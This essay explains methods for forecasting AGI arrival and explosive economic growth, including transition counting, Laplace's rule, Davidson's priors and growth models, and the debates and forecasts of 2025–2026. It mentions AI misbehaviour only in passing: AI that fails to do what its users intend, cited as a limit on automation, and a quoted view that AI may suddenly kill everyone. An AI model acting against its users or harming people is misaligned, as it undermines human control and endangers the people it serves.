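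Suppose transitions come once every ten doublings on average. A record of 15.5 doublings that starts at an arbitrary point will contain 1.55 transitions on average. A record of the same length that starts at a transition will contain 2.55 on average, because it also includes the one at the start. A forecaster who counts them all will conclude that transitions come about every six doublings.

One correction is to leave out the event that starts the clock. Only the industrial transition then counts, and the output clock gives a probability of 19%. Another is to start the record well before the first transition, although this relies on Deevey's guesses about prehistoric population. Roodman's longest series, which starts in 1 million BCE, contains about 20.5 doublings.

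| Record starts | Transitions counted | Calendar clock | Output clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | Farming and industry | 1.2% | 34% |
| 10,000 BCE | Industry | 0.6% | 19% |
| 1 million BCE | Farming and industry | 0.015% | 27% |
| 1 million BCE | Language, farming and industry | 0.02% | 37% |

Adding nearly a million years of history cuts the calendar estimate for farming and industry by a factor of about 80. It lowers the output estimate only from 34% to 27%, because output doubled just five times in those years. Counting language as a transition raises the output estimate to 37%. With the bias removed, the output estimate ranges from 19% to 37%, depending on the starting date and whether language is counted.

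### Laplace's rule of succession

Dividing events by time breaks down when an event has never happened, because it gives a probability of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After k successes in n trials, the chance of success in the next trial is then:

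(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three sunrises in three days, the rule gives an 80% chance of a sunrise on the fourth day, while a simple proportion would give 100%.

With thousands of trials, the imaginary failure hardly matters, but the imaginary success still matters if there have been few real successes. Laplace's rule gives a 1.9% chance of another transition by 2100 if we count two in 12,000 years, the same chance the earlier table gives for three transitions. If we treat each of the 16 doublings of output as a trial, the rule gives a 40% chance of a transition in the next three doublings, compared with 31% from the constant-rate formula.

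Davidson applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth conference in 1956, and no one had built AGI by the end of 2020, which makes 64 failed yearly trials. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of failing in each of the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

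Davidson presents this answer but rejects it. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives success a 50% chance, so in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length chosen for a trial, even when nothing about AI research changes. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with monthly ones.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

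Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50% with something more sensible. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first trial
- the number of imaginary, or "virtual", successes, which determines how slowly failures lower that chance
- the date when trials began
- the definition of a trial

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is 1 / (N + n/v). With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, 64 failures lower the yearly chance to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. Under Laplace's rule, the same 64 failures lower the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66. The failures reduce the 1/300 estimate by a smaller proportion because a forecaster who starts with a low probability already expects a long wait.

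Davidson chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of AGI in the first year | Davidson's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3000, perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
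| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for having picked only successes. The third class guards against an absurd result. If researchers are working on ten such technologies and the method gives each a high chance of success, it will predict many revolutions that nobody expects.

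The second class is another version of the count of transitions. Davidson assumed two transformative events in history and made the chance of another proportional to technological progress. A constant chance of 1/130 a year would give a 44% chance over 75 years, higher than even the uncorrected 34% from the output clock. Davidson used the estimate only as an upper bound on the chance of AGI, because AGI is less likely than a transformative development of any kind.

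He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. The next table shows how this and the other choices change the result. The rows for virtual successes and starting dates use 1/300.

| Choice | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000, 1/300, 1/100 | 1.5%, 4.2%, 8.9% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5, 1 | 3.6%, 4.2% |
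| Starting date | 5000 BCE, 1650, 1956, 2000 | 0.2%, 2.3%, 4.2%, 4.8% |
| Starting in 5000 BCE, with years weighted by economic growth | – | 2.7% |
| Definition of a trial (central estimates) | Year, research effort, computing power | 4%, 8%, 15% |

For AGI, as for transitions, the starting date matters much less when ancient years are given less weight. If every calendar year counts equally, starting in 5000 BCE, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, makes AGI seem very unlikely. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth, the 7,000 years before 1956 shrank to the equivalent of 220 modern years, and the probability rose to 2.7%. Weighting by population reduced them to 168.

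The definition of a trial changes the result because some inputs to AI research were growing quickly. In one version, each 1% increase in the total research effort to date is a trial. Davidson estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so trials in AI were accumulating unusually fast. In another version, each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system is a trial. Davidson expected computing to become about 100 times cheaper by 2036 and spending on it to rise too, so many trials were still to come. That estimate was also higher because about half of its weight was on versions in which trials began only recently.

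For the final estimate, Davidson gave 30% weight to each of the three definitions and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for how unlikely the failure to develop AGI so far would be under each one. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a visual guide to the method, stresses the assumption that each year has the same unknown chance of success. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic but argues that the inputs drive the results. He also tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave a much lower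 chance in the early years, but after about fifty years its estimate was within a factor of two of the simple version's.

A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum post about the work, suggested another clock, the number of people interested in when AI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially until AGI, about half of those people live within the last doubling, so someone asking the question today should expect AGI fairly soon. With so many clocks available, a forecaster could pick one to suit a conclusion, so the choice needs a reason that does not depend on the forecast it produces, such as evidence that the quantity drives invention.

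### How the 2036 forecast has aged

Davidson made his 8% forecast in 2021 and deliberately excluded evidence of how capable AI systems were or how fast they were improving. He asked what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they knew only what resources had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. Each year without AGI lowers the probability this person should give to its arrival by 2036. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built it by 2025, the central estimate would fall to 4.6%.

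Forecasters who do follow the technology have instead moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These definitions differ somewhat from Davidson's, but far too little to explain the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, the kind of evidence Davidson had set aside.

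He had warned that his method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. By late 2026, there was much more evidence of this kind than in 2021, so the 8% is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. It is still useful for showing that decades of failure were never a strong reason to think AGI was far away.

### Whether two events are enough

Two events leave the underlying rate very uncertain. If we treat the transitions to farming and industry as random arrivals, a standard 90% confidence interval for the expected number of transitions in a record of this length runs from 0.36 to 6.3. The 34% probability on the output clock could then be anything from 7% to 73%, while the probability on the calendar clock could be anything from 0.2% to 3.9%. These ranges do not overlap, so the difference between the clocks is larger than the uncertainty from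 having only two events.

The count still makes very high and very low rates of transition unlikely. If transitions came on average once per doubling of output, the chance of seeing two or fewer in 15.5 doublings would be about 1 in 40,000. If they came once per hundred doublings, the chance of seeing at least two would be about 1%. The true rate is probably between these, and we couldn't narrow it this much using only the steady growth of the last 150 years. Forecasting steady growth without counting transitions doesn't avoid the choice of past data, because that forecast also depends on where its record starts.

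Besides relying on a small sample, the formula treats farming and industry as two draws from the same process, although they may share nothing except a rise in growth. Two events cannot show whether the rate of transitions is constant, rising or falling. We also chose the events after seeing which changes turned out to matter, and a person in 1850 might have chosen different ones.

Kremer's isolated regions could add a few cases. The Old World and the Americas took up farming separately, which makes farming look less like a lucky accident. But the regions were no longer isolated when industry began, so industry, the transition that matters most for a forecast, remains a single case.

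For someone with no other information about this century, 19% to 37% is a reasonable starting range for the chance of another transition by 2100, but even a modest amount of better evidence should override it. The count would produce the same range whether AI research was stalled or advancing quickly, because the only present-day information it uses is the rate of economic growth.

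## Deciding whether AI belongs with the past transitions

A forecaster who uses history to predict how AI will affect economic growth has to decide which past changes AI resembles. If AI is like farming and industry, growth could become many times faster. If it is like electricity and computers, growth should stay close to its present rate, since US income per person kept rising by about 2% a year while those technologies spread.

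*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, groups AI with electricity and the internet as an important but "normal" technology. They argue that even if researchers improve AI quickly, it will take decades for companies to turn it into products and for people and institutions to reorganize around those products. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

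Slow adoption is a strong reason to expect a delay between better AI and faster growth. It is a weaker reason to expect that growth will never speed up, because it spreads an effect out over time without necessarily making it smaller. The argument also assumes that people will keep doing the reorganizing that adoption requires.

### Arguing over the reference class

Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the choice of reference class in blog posts in 2008. Hanson put AI in a sequence with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolated from the earlier cases. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, objected that extrapolation works only if the same causes still operate. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. Human engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend, so it would be a poor guide if machines that think a million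 times faster took over the engineering. Yudkowsky was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

He also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the sequence of growth modes did not continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which is much less confident than his description of the next mode's growth rate as "remarkably precise" would suggest.

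In a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each side compares AI with different past events, which support different forecasts. One blogger had grouped the idea of self-improving AI with past beliefs that a new world was coming, all of which had proved wrong. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design joined evolution as a source of new things, since neither could have been predicted from earlier trends.

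Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for cases such as student homework. Students who planned to finish ten days before a deadline typically finished one day before, and researchers could check this against many similar assignments. He thought we could learn much less about self-improving AI from the transitions to farming and industry.

Hanson replied that he had never meant one projection to end the discussion. He thought the question was how well people had tested the concepts behind each forecast. Economists had applied their concepts to many historical events, whereas "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had no comparable record. Both objections are reasonable, and an explanation of past growth could address both if we could test it against history and use it to work out what AI would have to do to change growth.

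### Restoring the feedback that ended around 1880

Davidson offers such an explanation. He chooses the relevant period by asking whether extra output leads to extra labor.

| Period | What extra output leads to | Can output increase the supply of labor? | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, who have more ideas | Yes | Rising |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people, but not more of them | No | Roughly constant |
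| With AI that can replace workers | More AI systems, which have more ideas | Yes | Rising |

Electricity and computers did not raise growth for long because they made workers more productive but could not replace them entirely, so the supply of people still limited the economy. The last 150 years are therefore good evidence about technologies that help workers, but much weaker evidence about one that replaces them.

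Whether growth accelerates depends on how strong the feedback is. In one of Davidson's models, output pays for machines, and machines help to produce both output and new technology. Growth accelerates if:

β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%, and β is the same for research. The term 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and Davidson sets it at 3 based on US data.

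The condition describes one trip around the loop. A 1% improvement in technology eventually lets the economy support 1/(1 − α)% more machines, and each 1% increase in machines improves technology by β/3%. If α and β are both 0.4, roughly the present contribution of machines, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.22%, and the effect fades. If AI does all the work, α and β might both be 0.9, which leaves some role for fixed inputs such as land. A 1% improvement then leads to a further 3%, and growth accelerates. When α and β are equal, the threshold between fading and accelerating is 0.75.

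Davidson puts limited weight on this exact threshold because more general models don't share it. He prefers a model that treats the economy as many separate tasks. In that model, automating one batch of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so lasting acceleration requires automation to keep spreading. If some essential tasks can never be automated, they eventually limit growth.

The best reason to group AI with the period before 1880 is that AI could restore the link between output and labor, but this argument relies on a disputed account of that period. If growth instead rose in one step around the Industrial Revolution because of coal, institutions or trade, restoring that link might raise growth less than Davidson expects.

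### Davidson's ignorance story and his 30%

Davidson describes an "ignorance story" for people who distrust all the growth models. In this story, we don't know why growth rose so much over 10,000 years or why income in the leading economies has grown steadily since about 1900, so we shouldn't confidently expect explosive growth or rule it out. Someone who believes that growth rises in steps should accept this too, unless they can explain why there will be no more steps. It isn't enough that they can't imagine the next one, since people in 1600 could not have imagined industry.

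The ignorance story is a good argument against giving explosive growth almost no chance. But it doesn't provide a probability, and it would be compatible with either 5% or 50%.

Davidson put some weight on it but more on the mechanism, and in 2021 he estimated a probability of about 30% for explosive growth by 2100. He reached it in four steps:

1. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 there would be a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. The 2080 date leaves two decades for growth to build up.
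2. If so, he gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth.
3. He gave a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it.
4. If the virtual worker did not arrive in time, he gave a 2% chance of explosive growth from some other cause.

The first three numbers multiply to 27%, and the last adds about one percentage point. Davidson wrote that on a different day his answer might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

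He considered a slowdown more likely than an explosion. He gave a 40% chance that income per person would grow by less than about 1.5% a year, 25% to growth staying in its recent range, and 8% to a sustained rise above 5% that stopped short of 30%. (The figures do not add up to 100% because he rounded them.)

The 45% now looks the most out of date. The AI Futures Project's forecasts show that some people who follow the technology closely expect AI to outperform top experts within a few years. Raising the 45% to 90% and leaving the other numbers unchanged gives a 54% chance of explosive growth. Most of the remaining disagreement is then about how such AI would affect the economy.

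### Benjamin Jones's objections

The economist Benjamin Jones, who has written about AI and growth, reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He agreed that growth had accelerated a great deal but questioned measuring the acceleration as a ratio. Today's growth of 3% a year is ten times the early rate if that rate was 0.3%, but a hundred times if it was 0.03%, so the ratio depends heavily on early growth rates, the least reliable data in the record. The difference is about three percentage points in both cases, and adding another three would give growth of about 6%.

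Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 who reasoned from differences would have dismissed 3% growth as impossible. He also suggested comparing only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, so that no one can choose an arbitrarily low starting rate. His reply is a good argument against ruling out 30% growth. But Jones is right that history supports another rise in growth much better than it supports a rise of any particular size.

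Jones also noted that 30% annual growth would multiply income about 700-fold in 25 years, while US income today is only about 100 times the minimum needed to survive. Growing that fast would mean replacing most equipment and infrastructure every few years, despite resistance from the owners and workers whose assets and skills would lose their value.

Davidson answered that some people already consume $1 million in goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. Growth of 30% a year would bring everyone to that level in about 18 years and might not require many new inventions. This makes the first hundredfold increase easier to picture, although some of what rich people buy, such as land in the best locations, can't be produced in larger quantities.

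Jones's case centers on bottlenecks. As some goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on things that are still hard to produce, and those come to determine how fast the economy grows. In 2018, an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Productivity like that made food cheap, and farming shrank from about half of US output to a few percent. The number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall growth. Self-driving cars would save drivers' labor, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

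This is good evidence that spectacular progress in part of the economy does not necessarily raise total growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do every task, because past automation always left people with work that machines could not do. Jones doubted that AI would get that far, and wrote that a few remaining bottlenecks would be enough to prevent explosive growth.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

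In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

One of their arguments does not require AI to produce new ideas. In it, companies could buy digital workers as productive as the average American. Each would cost about $15,000 at the assumed computing prices if its software were as efficient as the human brain. An economy that invested a fifth of its output in digital workers and other equipment could then grow by 30% a year, because each worker would quickly produce enough to pay for more. This argument doesn't depend on ancient growth data, but it relies on a very uncertain estimate of how much computing the brain does and leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

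Erdil and Besiroglu found many of the counterarguments weak because the people making them rarely calculated how much the proposed limit would constrain growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, notes that energy use could expand about 1,000-fold, so an energy shortage need not stop growth early. The counterarguments they took most seriously were regulation, the possibility that automation takes a century or more, and difficulty in making AI do what its users intend. If people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks because they couldn't trust AI with them, that could prevent explosive growth.

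Jones and the two reviewers therefore agree that a modest share of work left to people could determine whether growth becomes explosive, but they disagree about how likely such work is to remain.

### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

Recent growth forecasts range from almost no change to several doublings a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares some of them. Its low-end forecast, based on an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI would add 0.12 percentage points to annual growth. Its high-end forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

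The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts of US growth from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2045–2049, somewhat above official projections.

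Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. The median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in 2045–2049, and gave a 90% chance that it would be below 7%. The median AI expert expected 5.3%. When economists explained their caution, they most often mentioned slow adoption, and they compared even AI this capable to electrification, cars and personal computers.

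| Forecast | Expected growth | History or evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.12 points a year above trend | Likely savings on tasks AI can do in the near term |
| Median economist, all scenarios | 2.5% (US, 2045–2049) | Electrification, cars and personal computers |
| Median economist, rapid AI progress | 3.5% (US, 2045–2049) | The same |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of 30% or more this century | Growth models that also explain the acceleration before industry |
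| Aschenbrenner | Possibly 30% or more by 2030 | The jump in growth during the Industrial Revolution |

The forecasts differ largely by which past transitions they use. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

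Another survey suggests that experts can badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about growth, or the reverse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts on one panel in 2025 gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. The same panel's median expert thought that by 2040, AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". Electricity could arguably be called that too, so the answer does not imply faster growth.

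Comparisons between these forecasts often go wrong because people lose track of their conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu describe Davidson's 30% as the probability of explosive growth if advanced AI arrives, but that figure already accounts for the chance that advanced AI doesn't arrive. Davidson's estimate assuming it does was 60%. Karger and colleagues make the same mistake with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds.

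### Early signs in the 2026 data

If Hanson's model with added modes is right, the next growth mode should be visible before it takes over, as a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new mode's rate. Britain's manufacturing sector, for example, grew much faster than the rest of the economy before industrialization noticeably affected total output. We could look for a small sector that grows extremely fast and does not slow down as it gets larger.

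AI companies pass the first half of this test. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, revenue doubles about every three and a half months, close to the three-month doubling time in one version of Hanson's forecast.

The match is probably a coincidence, because the growth was already slowing. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, so its doubling time lengthened from a little over two months to more than five. Most fast-growing companies slow down like this as they run out of customers who are easy to win, and we notice these companies because they grew quickly.

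| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | About 1,100% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 plans against 2025 | Up to 80% |
| US output, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% |
| US output per hour, third quarter of 2026, on a year earlier | 2.1% |

The output figure comes from Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), and the productivity figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release the same month. The 4.3% growth may not be the start of a transition, since Axios attributed the latest upward revision partly to business investment in building AI infrastructure. The four companies' planned spending, as Fortune and Tom's Hardware reported it, rose by as much as $330 billion in a year, about 1% of US output. Not all of that adds to US output, because companies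 import much of the equipment and build some of the data centers abroad.

Building data centers raises output during construction, as building railways did, whether or not they later make workers more productive. Output per hour is therefore a better test, and its growth was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Companies are investing because of what they expect from AI, but the productivity figures show little effect so far.

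Davidson discusses seven tests for an approaching explosion that the economist William Nordhaus had proposed earlier, using measures such as productivity, wages and capital's share of income. With US data up to 2014, five tests showed no movement toward an explosion, and the other two showed movement so slow that the explosion would not arrive until around 2100. Capital's share may now be rising. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of US income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. We would expect workers' share to fall if machines were replacing them, but it could also fall for many other reasons.

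Weak productivity growth is evidence against explosive growth in the next few years, but only weak evidence about later decades. AI revenue is still too small to affect national figures much. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, at an annual rate, is about 0.2% of US output. If it kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would pass $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of output, in less than two years. Either revenue growth would then slow sharply or the revenue would start to show up in national statistics, so productivity growth could be a clearer test by the end of 2028.

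*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's view that growth will probably stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, output statistics won't show in advance what AI will do.

### Combining history with a mechanism

A forecaster who finds Davidson's mechanism plausible but unproven can use it for part of the forecast and use history for the rest:

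probability = w × a × b + (1 − w) × r × c × d

The first part assumes the mechanism is right, and the second is for someone who doesn't trust it. The values below for explosive growth beginning by 2100 are assumptions to illustrate the method.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Weight on the mechanism | 0.6 |
| a | Chance that AI able to replace nearly all workers arrives by 2080 | 0.8 |
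| b | Chance that it then overcomes every bottleneck to 30% growth | 0.6 |
| r | Weight on the long record instead of the steady growth since 1870 | 0.5 |
| c | Chance of another transition by 2100, from counting past ones | 0.28 |
| d | Chance that this transition takes growth above 30% | 0.5 |

The value of w is below the 80% weight Davidson gave to theories in which new ideas drive growth, because the evidence for acceleration before 1500 is very poor. The value of a is higher than his 45% because AI has advanced a lot since 2021, and b is lower than his 75% to allow for Jones's objections. The value of c is the midpoint of the 19% to 37% range from counting transitions. The value of d is a half because the size of the next rise can't be estimated from history. The steady record since 1870 adds nothing to the probability, because growth that stays near 2% never becomes explosive.

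With these values, the mechanism contributes 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 28.8%. History contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 2.8%. The total is about 32%. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| w, weight on the mechanism | 0.3–0.9 | 19–44% |
| a, arrival of AI | 0.45–0.95 | 19–37% |
| b, no bottleneck | 0.2–0.75 | 12–39% |
| r, weight on the long record | 0.25–1 | 30–34% |
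| c, chance of another transition | 0.19–0.37 | 31–33% |
| d, size of the transition | 0.25–0.75 | 30–33% |

The number of past transitions counted hardly affects the total for someone who gives the mechanism this much weight. If they reject the mechanism, the total falls to 7% and depends heavily on the choices about history. It is about 1% with r, c and d at the low ends of their ranges, and 28% with all three at the high ends.

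A forecaster using the formula can easily count the same evidence twice. The acceleration of growth over 10,000 years is part of the case for the mechanism, so a forecaster who raises w because of that acceleration should not also raise r because of it.

New evidence should change only the inputs it bears on. AI solving a famous mathematical problem is a reason to raise *a*, but it provides little evidence about *b*. Several years of unusually fast productivity growth would be a reason to raise *b*. A reliable estimate of how many people were alive in 1 CE would affect *w*, because it would help show whether growth was already accelerating when more output still led to more people.
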